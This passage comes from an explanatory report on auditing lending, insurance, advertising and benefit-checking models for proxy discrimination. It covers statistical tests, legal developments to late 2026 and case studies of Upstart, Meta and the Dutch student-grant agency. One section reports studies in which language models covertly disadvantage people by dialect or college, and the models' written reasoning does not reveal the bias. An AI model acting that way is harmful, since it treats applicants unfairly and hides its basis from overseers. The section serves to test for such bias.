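| SHAP on a ranking rule | Logged predictions for each post, and the rule or a way to run it | The weights |
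| Test for induced discrimination | Training data with the protected attribute, and the training method | Much of the training procedure |

If the auditor has only past decisions and can't run the model, they can't do any of these computations. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) offers a substitute that measures how much information about the protected attribute appears in both an input and the decisions. This can point to suspicious inputs but can't show that the model used them.

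The risk of disclosure is greatest for simple models. In the video example, dividing the SHAP value for replies (0.5) by the distance from the average (0.05) gives the secret weight of 10 exactly. Explanations of individual decisions also carry more information than the decisions alone. *XAudit* (2022) found that such explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, and they could likewise help a competitor copy the model with fewer queries. An auditor can limit disclosure by keeping individual SHAP values in the working papers and publishing only group averages, rounded and with minor inputs combined. A report could state that postcode accounts for about two-thirds of the 12-point gap without revealing how the bank scores any particular postcode.

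## Testing whether a model uses stand-ins for protected attributes

SHAP can show that postcode accounts for most of the gap between two groups' scores, but not whether postcode is standing in for ethnicity or carrying real information about repayment. To find out, an auditor measures the gap in outcomes, checks whether the permitted inputs reveal the protected attribute, and checks whether the model's output depends on what they reveal. The auditor also asks whether the model's owner has a good enough reason to use those inputs.

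### The gap in outcomes

Suppose a bank approves 480 of 800 majority applicants and 90 of 200 minority applicants. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, so the ratio is 45 / 60 = 0.75. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor divides it by its standard error, which is how much it would typically vary from sample to sample if both groups had the same underlying approval rate (here 57%):

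z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.57 × 0.43 × (1/800 + 1/200)) ≈ 3.8

Chance alone would produce a z-score this far from zero about once in 8,000 samples.

The four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion, is a quicker check. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning, and this bank's ratio is below that. But the rule doesn't account for sample size. A bank that approved 48 of 80 applicants from one group and 9 of 20 from the other would have the same ratio, with a z-score of only 1.2. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 96% of the other, the ratio of approval rates is 0.97, which passes, even though the lender refuses the second group four times as often.

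Passing the four-fifths rule doesn't clear a model either. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) describes a racially biased policing model that is adjusted by lowering the risk scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the groups' averages match. Members whose scores weren't lowered are as badly off as before. The rule is therefore only a screen, and an auditor should report the two rates, their ratio and the z-score together.

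### Whether the inputs reveal the protected attribute

The auditor next trains a separate model to predict the protected attribute from the inputs the bank's model uses, first one at a time and then all together. Testing inputs only one at a time can miss combinations that reveal the attribute. Suppose two factories each employ 100 minority workers and 100 majority workers. In the first, the minority workers all work nights and the majority workers all work days, and in the second the shifts are reversed. Neither the factory nor the shift alone predicts ethnicity, but together they reveal it exactly.

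Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, tested how well 11 permitted rating factors together predicted gender in about 172,600 European insurance records. The AUC was 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. They tested the predictor on the same records used to train it, which tends to overstate its accuracy, so an auditor should hold some records back for testing.

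As with the Taiwanese credit-card data, a high AUC would not show that the model under audit uses the information.

### Whether the model uses that information

Datta and colleagues proposed a definition under which a model uses a proxy if some intermediate step in its calculation is statistically associated with the protected attribute and also influences the final output. To measure influence in a yes-or-no model, the auditor replaces that step's value with the value for another person chosen at random, leaves everything else alone, and counts how often the decision changes. Income could have a large influence without being a proxy if it is not associated with the protected attribute, and a postcode score that the model multiplies by zero is not a proxy because it has no influence.

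Yeom and colleagues adapted this to linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. A component P is any part of that sum, and may include only a fraction of an input's contribution. For a protected attribute Z:

association = (correlation between P and Z)²

influence = variance of P / variance of the score

Suppose a bank's score is 3 × income + 4 × postcode rating, where the two inputs are uncorrelated and each is scaled to a variance of 1. Ethnicity has a correlation of 0.8 with the postcode rating and none with income. The variance of the score is 9 + 16 = 25.

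| Component | Association with ethnicity | Influence on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × income | 0 | 0.36 |
| 4 × postcode rating | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Whole score | 0.41 | 1 |

If the auditor has set both thresholds at 0.5, the postcode component is a proxy, even though the score as a whole falls below the association threshold. If the bank cut the weight on postcode from 4 to 1, the component's influence would drop to 0.1 and it would no longer count as a proxy. The definition does not set the thresholds, so the auditor should choose them before seeing the results.

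A real model has infinitely many components, because a component can include any fraction of each input, so Yeom and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly. A faster version of their method can prove that a linear model has no proxy above the thresholds, but it sometimes raises a false alarm. They tested the method on two law-enforcement datasets and also let it exempt one input whose use might be justified. In one dataset, the strongest remaining proxy was then much weaker, which suggests that most of the problem came from that input.

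The exemption matters because any association with the protected attribute is suspect under the definition. If two groups' average scores differ, the whole score is associated with group membership, even if the difference comes entirely from income. Datta and colleagues' original method is also too slow for large models. For a neural network, an auditor is more likely to change inputs and rerun the model, or to compare versions trained with and without the protected attribute.

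### The insurance definition

Insurers have their own version of the problem, because their business is to charge people different prices for different risks. Mathias Lindholm and colleagues proposed a definition in 2022 that separates an input's own link to cost from what it gives away about the customer's group. Suppose the expected yearly claims are 200 for each person in group 1 and 100 for each person in group 0. Group 1 makes up 80% of one district and 20% of another, and the districts are the same size. An insurer that never sees anyone's group, but prices accurately by district, will charge:

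first district: 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180

second district: 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120

The district has no effect on claims here. It only helps the insurer guess the customer's group. To remove the guess, Lindholm and colleagues use the same kind of averaging as Grabowicz and colleagues, weighting the groups by their shares of all customers, which are half and half:

both districts: 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150

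As Abootalebi and colleagues restate it, proxy discrimination occurs only if the permitted inputs carry information about the group and expected cost differs between people in different groups who have the same inputs. If either condition is missing, the two kinds of price are the same.

The definition still allows prices to differ between districts. If bad roads add 30 to everyone's claims in the first district, the prices without proxy effects become 180 and 150. Group 1 still pays more on average, 174 against 156, because more of its members live near the bad roads. A price list can therefore be free of proxy discrimination in this sense and still fail a test for equal average prices. The method also requires knowing each group's expected costs, so an insurer has to collect the protected attribute to remove its influence on prices.

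Abootalebi and colleagues used this definition to measure how much of a price change is due to proxying. They enter a customer's details into the pricing formula twice, once where the details affect expected cost directly and once where they affect the guess about the customer's group. Changing only the second copy isolates the proxy effect. In the example with bad roads, moving from the second district to the first raises the group-blind price from 120 to 210. The roads account for 30 of that increase and the guess about the group for 60.

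The researchers tested the measure on two insurance datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. In the first, a motor portfolio of 100,000 policies, women's expected claims were about 33% lower than those of otherwise similar men, and age only weakly predicted gender. The proxy effect of age was small compared with its direct effect. When the researchers reassigned genders so that age predicted them about ten times as strongly, the proxy effect also grew about tenfold, as it should, but the direct effect still outweighed it.

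For 1,000 customers in the second set, which has 11 rating factors, changing one factor at a time produced a median direct effect of 9.6% of the average premium and a median proxy effect of 0.24%. Customers in one category had fewer claims and were more likely to be female, and women in these data had slightly more claims than comparable men. The direct effect therefore lowered the price in that category, while the proxy effect raised it a little.

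These small effects can help an insurer decide whether a costly change to its prices is worthwhile, but they are weak evidence about other attributes. Abootalebi and colleagues cite evidence of strong proxy effects for ethnicity in a motor insurance portfolio. They also measured simple pricing models they had fitted themselves, so an auditor of a deployed model would have to check whether the insurer's actual prices behave in the same way.

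### Explaining single decisions by logic

Both definitions so far use averages and correlations. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, start from a single decision. They explain it by finding a smallest set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the same decision whatever the other facts are. They then add background knowledge about which combinations of facts occur in reality. If everyone who fits the explanation has the same gender, the explanation is a factor in proxy discrimination, even though it doesn't include gender.

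In their example, Sonna and Grastien use a small neural network and a public dataset of German credit applicants. The network rates a man called Yahya a good risk, and the explanation includes the facts that he is single and wants to buy a car. No single woman in the dataset was borrowing for a car, so the explanation fits only men. The researchers then find a matching explanation for women, with the same facts about age, savings and loan duration, that leads to the same decision. They conclude that the network treated Yahya fairly, although his explanation depended on a proxy.

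The method can catch a combination of inputs that matters for only a few applicants, which an average would hide. But it counts inputs as a proxy only if they establish the protected attribute with certainty. Living in a district where 80% of residents belong to a minority does not prove a person's ethnicity, so the district alone would not count. The method can also treat gaps in the data as facts about the world. The usual public version of the German dataset records no single women, surely because of how it was coded and not because none borrowed money. Sonna and Grastien reduced every input to yes or no and left tests on larger, real-world datasets to future work.

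### Purpose and alternatives

Even a strong proxy may have a legitimate use. US employment law offers a sensible order of questions, set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The complaining party must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

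An auditor can test a lender's stated purpose for using an input by checking whether the input predicts repayment within each group. In the insurance example without bad roads, the district appears to predict claims when the auditor pools everyone, with averages of 180 and 120, but it predicts nothing within either group. An input that is predictive only in the pooled data is probably useful to the model because it reveals group membership. If postcode still predicts default within each group, the lender has a much better case for using it.

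The auditor can then search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that does the job about as well with a smaller gap. Such a model can often be found because developers make many arbitrary choices, and different choices can give nearly equal accuracy. The auditor retrains the model without certain inputs, with different settings or with a penalty on the gap, and records the accuracy and approval ratio each time. Suppose the bank's model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one 78% of the time, with an approval ratio of 0.75. If a version without postcode does so 77.9% of the time, with a ratio of 0.86, the bank will have trouble justifying its use of postcode.

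The auditor should choose the alternative model on one set of applicants and confirm it on another. With 200 minority applicants, an approval rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the best of 100 candidate models may look good partly by luck. The auditor and the bank should also agree in advance how much accuracy the alternative can lose and still count as performing "about as well", since a tenth of a point can be worth a lot of money to a large lender. Searching for alternatives requires the training data and method, which an outsider with black-box access does not have.

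### Accuracy and rival measures of fairness

Insurers have a serious objection to removing proxy effects. They are supposed to charge each customer the expected cost of that customer's claims, a principle called actuarial fairness. If everyone pays 150, group 0 pays 50 more than its expected cost and group 1 pays 50 less. A rival can then charge 120 in the second district and take the customers there. The first insurer keeps the other district, where claims average 180, and loses an average of 30 per policy.

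This is a good argument against asking one insurer to act alone, but a weaker one against a rule that binds all insurers, because no rival could then undercut the shared price by guessing which groups customers belong to. Legislators have accepted some loss of accuracy before. Since December 2012, EU insurers have been barred from charging men and women different premiums for new policies, even where their claims differ. Accuracy is also less useful when the outcome being predicted is flawed. Yeom and colleagues point out that past discrimination can taint that outcome, and a model that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce any bias in policing.

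There is also no single measure of fairness to aim for. Suppose a bank's model gives every applicant a high or low score, and the scores mean the same thing in both groups: 90% of people with the high score repay, and 40% of people with the low score do. The bank approves everyone with the high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| High score (approved) | 80 | 40 |
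| People who would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Would repay, but refused | 8 | 24 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 10% | 40% |

The score is equally reliable for both groups, but the bank turns away good borrowers in group B four times as often. It could equalise those refusal rates by approving some people in group B with low scores, but then approval would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. Equal approval rates would be a third aim and would require different decisions again. These aims conflict except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups that repay at the same rate.

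An auditor should choose the measure that fits the complaint. If people say that the bank turns away creditworthy minority applicants, the relevant measure is the one in the last row. Showing that the scores are equally reliable would not address their complaint.

### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

All these tests require data on which group each person belongs to, and often nobody has recorded it. US rules generally stop lenders from asking about an applicant's race, except in mortgage lending, and EU data-protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity.

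The most direct remedy is to ask applicants after the decision. Refused applicants may be less willing to answer, which can bias the result even if both groups respond to refusal in the same way. Suppose that in the first example, half of the approved applicants and a quarter of the refused ones reply. The survey would show approval rates of 75% and 62%, and the bank would pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.83. The bank knows how many people it refused, so the auditor can correct this by giving each refused respondent twice the weight of an approved one. The correction fails if refused minority applicants are less willing to reply than refused majority applicants.

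An auditor can avoid the survey by using a trusted third party that already holds the information, such as a national statistics office. The bank sends the third party identifiers and decisions, the third party matches them to its own records, and the auditor receives only the totals for each group, so the bank never learns anyone's ethnicity. The auditor should ask what share of approved and of refused applicants the third party managed to match, because people who have recently moved or changed their name are harder to match.

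If neither is possible, the auditor can infer ethnicity from names and addresses. The standard US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on both. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to the minority. The applicant's district is home to 2% of the country's minority population and 0.5% of its majority population. Then

probability of belonging to the minority = 0.40 × 0.02 / (0.40 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.005) ≈ 73%

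The formula assumes that surname and district are unrelated within each group. It also works badly for groups whose surnames are not distinctive and for people who took a spouse's name.

The errors can bias the measured gap as well as add noise. If the auditor assigns each of the bank's 1,000 applicants to the more likely group and misclassifies 40 minority and 40 majority applicants, the measured gap depends on which 80 people were misclassified.

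| How the auditor knows ethnicity | Majority approved | Minority approved | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True records | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| Inferred, with errors unrelated to approval | 59.25% | 48% | 11.25 |
| Inferred, with errors that follow the address | 60.75% | 42% | 18.75 |

The last row assumes that the 40 missed minority applicants live in mostly majority districts, where the bank approves 60% of them, and that the 40 misplaced majority applicants live in mostly minority districts, where it approves 45%. The inference then exaggerates the gap. Using the probabilities directly instead of assigning everyone to one group helps in some cases, but it doesn't correct errors that depend on where applicants live.

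If the auditor has inferred ethnicity partly from addresses, the second step of the test becomes circular when the suspected proxy is postcode, because the inferred ethnicity will always look predictable from postcode. A small survey of the bank's own applicants would let the auditor measure the error rates in the inferred ethnicities and see which way they bias the result.

### Paired prompts for language models

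When a language model reads job applications or loan letters, a first name or a turn of phrase may stand in for a protected attribute. The auditor can write pairs of prompts that differ only in that detail and compare the model's answers. For example, two loan applications might be identical except for the applicants' names, each common in a different ethnic group. The auditor can test dialect the same way by writing a prompt in two dialects while keeping its meaning constant.

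Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the model recommends approval for 500 of 1,000 applications with a majority name and 470 of the same 1,000 with a minority name. Treating these as separate samples gives a z-score of only 1.3. But suppose the model recommended approval only for the majority-name version in 60 pairs, only for the minority-name version in 30, and gave both versions the same answer in the rest. Comparing just the 90 pairs with different answers gives a z-score of (60 − 30) / √90 ≈ 3.2. Each pair should use a different application and different names, because a name also suggests age and social class, and one unusual name can determine the result.

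In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested whether language models use dialect as a stand-in for race. They gave the models matched texts in African American English and Standard American English. In a hypothetical trial where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English about 69% of the time and speakers of Standard American English about 62% of the time. The same models said fairly positive things when asked directly about African Americans, so a test that named the group would not have detected the problem.

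A result from a short prompt may not hold in real use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested leading models as screeners of job candidates. In simple tests, telling the models to avoid bias removed it. When they added realistic details, such as a real company's description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, so an auditor who tested only for bias against Black candidates or women would have found none. The bias also appeared when the only clue was the college a candidate had attended, and the models' written reasoning did not reveal it.

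These models are no longer the newest, so auditors need to measure the size and direction of the bias again in the models deployed now. A paired test also measures only the response to the detail the auditor changed. Applicants from two groups usually differ in many details, so the auditor still needs to measure the outcome gap among actual applicants.

### The law in December 2026

An auditor's findings may have very different legal consequences depending on where the model operates. US federal law still forbids intentional discrimination, so a lender that used postcodes in order to exclude an ethnic group would break it. Disparate impact is disputed. It means liability for a neutral practice that disproportionately hurts a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their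 guidance, rules and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

The change has gone furthest in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" that had been in the federal rules implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act since 1977. The removal took effect on 21 July 2026, and the new text states that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) adds that the bureau had already stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the rule on 29 October. This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over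 Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under it. In January 2026 the housing department, HUD (2026), proposed deleting its disparate-impact rules. NLIHC, a housing charity, explains that the proposal would not replace the rules and would leave the interpretation to the courts. The proposal could not undo the 2015 ruling.

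Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment discrimination statute in 1991, so agencies cannot remove it. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel interpreted it narrowly. The office would accept any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose, and would require the complaining party to bring specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. It also called the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to withdraw its interpretive part of those guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses that workers and state agencies could still sue under the statute, and advises employers to keep their records.

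The opinion also complicates the search for a less discriminatory model. Under it, even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, so a company that picks the model with the smaller racial gap could face a complaint from the group the other model favored. Yet under the same opinion, a complaining party is expected to show that a less discriminatory model exists, so somebody has to look for one. A company faces less legal risk if it can also defend the new model for reasons unrelated to race, for example because the old one relied on an input with no predictive value within either group.

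Public benefits often depend on federal money, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act applies when they do. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025, and the health department did the same on 24 July 2026, with immediate effect, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling had already barred individuals from suing over unintended effects under Title VI, so federal enforcement had depended on the agencies.

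Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rules since late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike them down, arguing that they push lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Its lawyers call the rules "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). A lender with customers in several states may therefore need the full set of tests even if no federal agency asks for them.

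EU law still covers unintended effects. It prohibits indirect discrimination, in which "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is allowed only if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The EU-wide ban covers sex and ethnic origin in goods and services, including loans and insurance. The general ban for disability, age, religion and sexual orientation applies only to employment, though many member states go further.

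In *CHEZ*, a 2015 Bulgarian case, the EU's Court of Justice considered an address as a stand-in for ethnicity. An electricity company had mounted its meters about six metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but at normal height elsewhere. The company said it did this to prevent tampering. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma. The court held that she could still rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because the practice disadvantaged her along with her neighbours.

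## What audits of lending, advertising and benefit-checking models found

Testing for proxies and searching for less discriminatory models are harder on a real system, because its owner has secrets to protect and can dispute the results. Outsiders have still audited an American lending platform, Meta's delivery of housing advertisements and the Dutch government's checks on student grants.

### Upstart's lending model

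Upstart runs an online platform that assesses personal loan applicants for banks. Its model uses education as well as credit history to predict whether each applicant will default or repay early. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a US advocacy group, published a test in which it requested loan quotes for the same imaginary applicant and changed only the college. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) recounts that, in this test, a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

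Upstart replied that about half of the price differences arose because its model and the credit report behind the quotes had both changed during the two and a half months of testing. SBPC rejected that explanation. An outsider who can only send queries cannot settle such a dispute, because the owner can update the model between queries.

Upstart had sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by their students' average admission-test scores. More than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. Before any audit began, Upstart switched to graduates' average income and adjusted the figures so that colleges where one minority makes up at least 80% of students counted, on average, the same as other colleges. The audit covered only the revised model, so it doesn't show how much these changes helped.

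In December 2020, SBPC, Upstart and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart paid the costs, up to $1.75 million, and the monitor's fee could not depend on its findings. The monitor chose the tests after consulting the parties, and Upstart had to supply the data. Upstart could withhold source code and details of its algorithm that the monitor did not reasonably need. The monitor could not publish Upstart's specific test results.

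Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, and the two organisations promised not to sue it over its platform in the meantime. If Upstart broke its promise, the organisations could end the agreement and regain the right to sue for discrimination, but they could not ask a court to make Upstart adopt the recommendations. A party could seek a court order only over a breach of confidentiality, such as the disclosure of Upstart's secrets.

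Relman Colfax's second report, from November 2021, explains how the monitor worked within Upstart's secrecy limits. Its analysts built an imitation of Upstart's model and used it to search for fairer versions. They would then retrain those versions on Upstart's systems to confirm the results. In the first proxy tests, the analysts saw generic labels instead of the inputs' names. Upstart supplied estimates of each person's race, based on surname and address, and of their sex, based on first name. The monitor later wrote that the safeguards made its testing much slower and more laborious than testing done inside a company. It had planned seven periodic reports by October 2023 but published three.

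The monitor looked for a less discriminatory model whenever a group's approval rate was below 90% of the comparison group's, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. The approval rate for Black applicants fell below this threshold in early 2021 and again in early 2022. Other groups' rates did not, and differences in loan prices were too small to trigger a search. The public reports don't give the approval rates, so readers can't tell whether the rate for Black applicants was closer to 89% or 60% of the comparison group's.

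The monitor looked for proxies by training models to predict borrowers' race and national origin from Upstart's inputs. It scored them with F1, a measure that penalises both false positives and missed cases and equals 1 for perfect prediction. The best model scored 0.495, compared with 0.434 for guessing from each group's share of borrowers. No single input stood out, and the monitor concluded that individual inputs were unlikely to be proxies for race.

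This evidence is weaker than it looks because the monitor, as it acknowledged, could not see which combinations of inputs Upstart's model forms internally. The race labels were also estimates, and errors in them tend to make inputs look less informative about race than they are.

The monitor found inputs that could predict whether a borrower was at least 62, but did not find that this was the main reason they helped predict repayment. Upstart still agreed to cap more of its inputs, which means treating all values above a limit as the same. For example, a model could treat all credit accounts more than ten years old as the same age.

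### How much accuracy a fairer model may lose

The monitor searched for alternatives by retraining the model with different combinations of inputs and different settings. Relman Colfax's third report, from September 2022, focuses on two of the retrained models, Model 2 and Model 4. Both would have raised approval rates for Black applicants, and Model 4 would have brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90.

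| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, in points on Upstart's own measure | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Change in the number of applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, but the monitor knew that the model predicted more defaults than occurred. Upstart would have earned fees from the extra loans, but its partners might have taken their money elsewhere if profits fell.

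The monitor measured how much the existing model's error varied to decide which losses of accuracy were acceptable. Upstart tests its model on several portions of its borrower data and averages the errors, and the monitor calculated that this average had a standard error of 10 points. It reasoned that Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty by using the model, so an alternative within 10 points was accurate enough. Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor asked it to apply the rule to future models instead of adopting Model 2.

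Upstart objected to the rule, preferring to test both models on the same portions of data and examine the differences directly. To see why this matters, suppose the existing model's errors on five portions are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each.

- By the monitor's method, the existing model averages 500 with a standard error of about 7. The alternative averages 505, which is within that range, so it is acceptable.
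- By Upstart's method, the alternative is worse every time, so it is clearly less accurate and Upstart may reject it.

Upstart's comparison is better for testing whether one model is less accurate than another, because it removes variation caused by some portions being harder to predict. But with enough data it will detect differences too small to matter. Upstart usually ignores an improvement of less than one point when deciding whether an update is worth the cost.

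The monitor was right to ask whether the difference matters, but its range is a poor way to answer because it shrinks as testing increases. The monitor estimated that using 15 portions instead of five would cut the range from 10 points to about 5, although it thought the 5-point range was probably too narrow. A lender that tested more would therefore have to give up less accuracy for fairness, even though the money at stake had not changed. The estimated effect on profit is more relevant, and a 3.6% fall is not obviously trivial.

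The monitor's best evidence that small differences fade in practice came from a test on later loans. The monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. But the analysts had used data up to early 2021 to choose which inputs to remove, so the alternative had indirectly benefited from the loans used to test it.

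Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, never agreed on whether a lender should have to adopt a fairer model that is less accurate. In its final report, from March 2024, Relman Colfax warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, because it has already tuned its existing one to score as well as possible on its chosen measure. The monitor also accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

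Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every update, uses the 90% threshold and searches for alternatives when a group falls below it. It planned to use its newest search technique only below 80%, citing the cost. Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor had not verified this, and the final report does not measure whether the gap in approvals narrowed.

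### Meta's housing advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's algorithms determine which of those people see it. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that these algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, a court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid the Act's maximum penalty of $115,054, stopped using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing ads, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System.

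The system compares the people eligible to see a housing ad with those who have seen it so far, by sex and estimated race or ethnicity. If the makeup of the two audiences differs, the system adjusts Meta's bids in the auctions for ad space to make them more similar. The "variance" is the share of the actual audience that would have to belong to a different demographic group for the two to match. For example, if the eligible audience is 60% white, 20% Black and 20% Hispanic, and the actual audience is 66% white, 16% Black and 18% Hispanic, the variance is 6%, because 4% of the actual audience would have to be Black instead of white and 2% Hispanic instead of white.

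In January 2023, the government and Meta agreed on targets for what share of ads must have a variance of no more than 10%, and what share must have no more than 5%. The Justice Department had Meta meet the targets in stages. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results as an outside reviewer and issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. The department's case summary doesn't mention who paid for the reviews.

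In one period, Guidehouse and Meta both calculated that 81.3% of the ads had a variance of at most 10% for estimated race or ethnicity, and that 58.8% had a variance of at most 5%. The required shares appear to have been 80.1% and 56.8%. Meta therefore passed, although nearly one in five ads had a variance above 10%. Guidehouse noted that the figures did not cover all housing ads.

Guidehouse checked Meta's methods for sampling eligible users, estimating their race from surnames and addresses, totalling how many times they saw each ad, and calculating the variance. It did not see individual-level data from the period, so it created artificial data representing ten days of ad delivery to supplement its analysis of Meta's totals. It also used artificial data to study how the privacy protection and the cut-off for estimating race might affect the results, according to its first review. Such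 a review can reveal a mistake in the method, but not whether the totals Meta supplied were right.

The measure misses some kinds of unequal access. It compares the people shown an ad with the advertiser's eligible audience, so if that audience contains few Black users, an ad can reach few of them and still have a variance of zero. It also counts views instead of people, so showing an ad ten times to one woman counts the same as showing it once to ten women.

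Basileal Imana and colleagues (2025) raised the second problem in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran real ads using only the tools available to any advertiser, and found that the system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. A landlord with a fixed budget would therefore reach fewer people. They also designed an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so reducing variance did not require the extra cost.

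Court oversight of Meta was to last until 27 June 2026, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Meta Implements New Housing Ads Platform After DOJ Fair Housing Settlement* (2023). Unless the court extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or submit to reviews, though the Fair Housing Act still applies to its ads.

### The Dutch checks on student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012 to 2023, the student-finance agency DUO used a scoring rule to help decide whom to investigate for falsely claiming to have moved out. The rule gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, were in vocational education or lived close to their parents. Staff then chose which students to investigate, which could include home visits.

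The rule did not use ethnicity or nationality. In 2023, Dutch journalists reported that students accused of misuse very often had a migration background, and DUO stopped using the rule. The government then paid for outside investigations by the accounting firm PwC and by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. The main obstacle was that the auditors needed to know students' origins, which are sensitive personal data. Trade secrets were less of a problem because the rule was simple and belonged to a public agency.

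Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, linked DUO's records to its own data on migration background and gave the auditors only totals for each group. The audit of more than 250,000 students found that those with a non-European migration background were more likely to get a high risk score than students of Dutch origin, because they were more often in vocational education and more often lived near their parents.

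A hypothetical example shows how such a rule can produce results that seem to confirm it. Suppose two groups have 10,000 students each, and 5% of students in each group cheat, regardless of their type of education. In the minority group, 60% of students are in vocational education, compared with 30% in the majority group. The agency checks 10% of vocational students and 2% of the rest, and it catches every cheating student it checks.

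| | Minority group | Majority group |
|---|---|---|
| Students checked | 680 | 440 |
| Cheats caught | 34 | 22 |
| Cheats not caught | 466 | 478 |

The agency's files would contain about 55% more cheats from the minority group, although both groups cheat equally often. If the agency used those files to improve its rule without allowing for how many students it had checked in each group, it would learn to check the minority group even more. It could avoid this mistake by comparing the share of checks that found a cheat, which is 5% for both groups.

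In March 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. That November, the government announced it would repay more than 10,000 students a total of about €61 million, without requiring each student to prove that the rule had singled them out unfairly.

### Access and the power to compel change

The Upstart monitor had the deepest access of the three, which it needed because the only way to show that a fairer model with similar accuracy exists is to train one. But the monitor's power depended on the threat of a lawsuit, and the two sides could not agree on what a court would require. That threat has weakened since July 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its lending rules. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts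 will accept the bureau's reading of the law.

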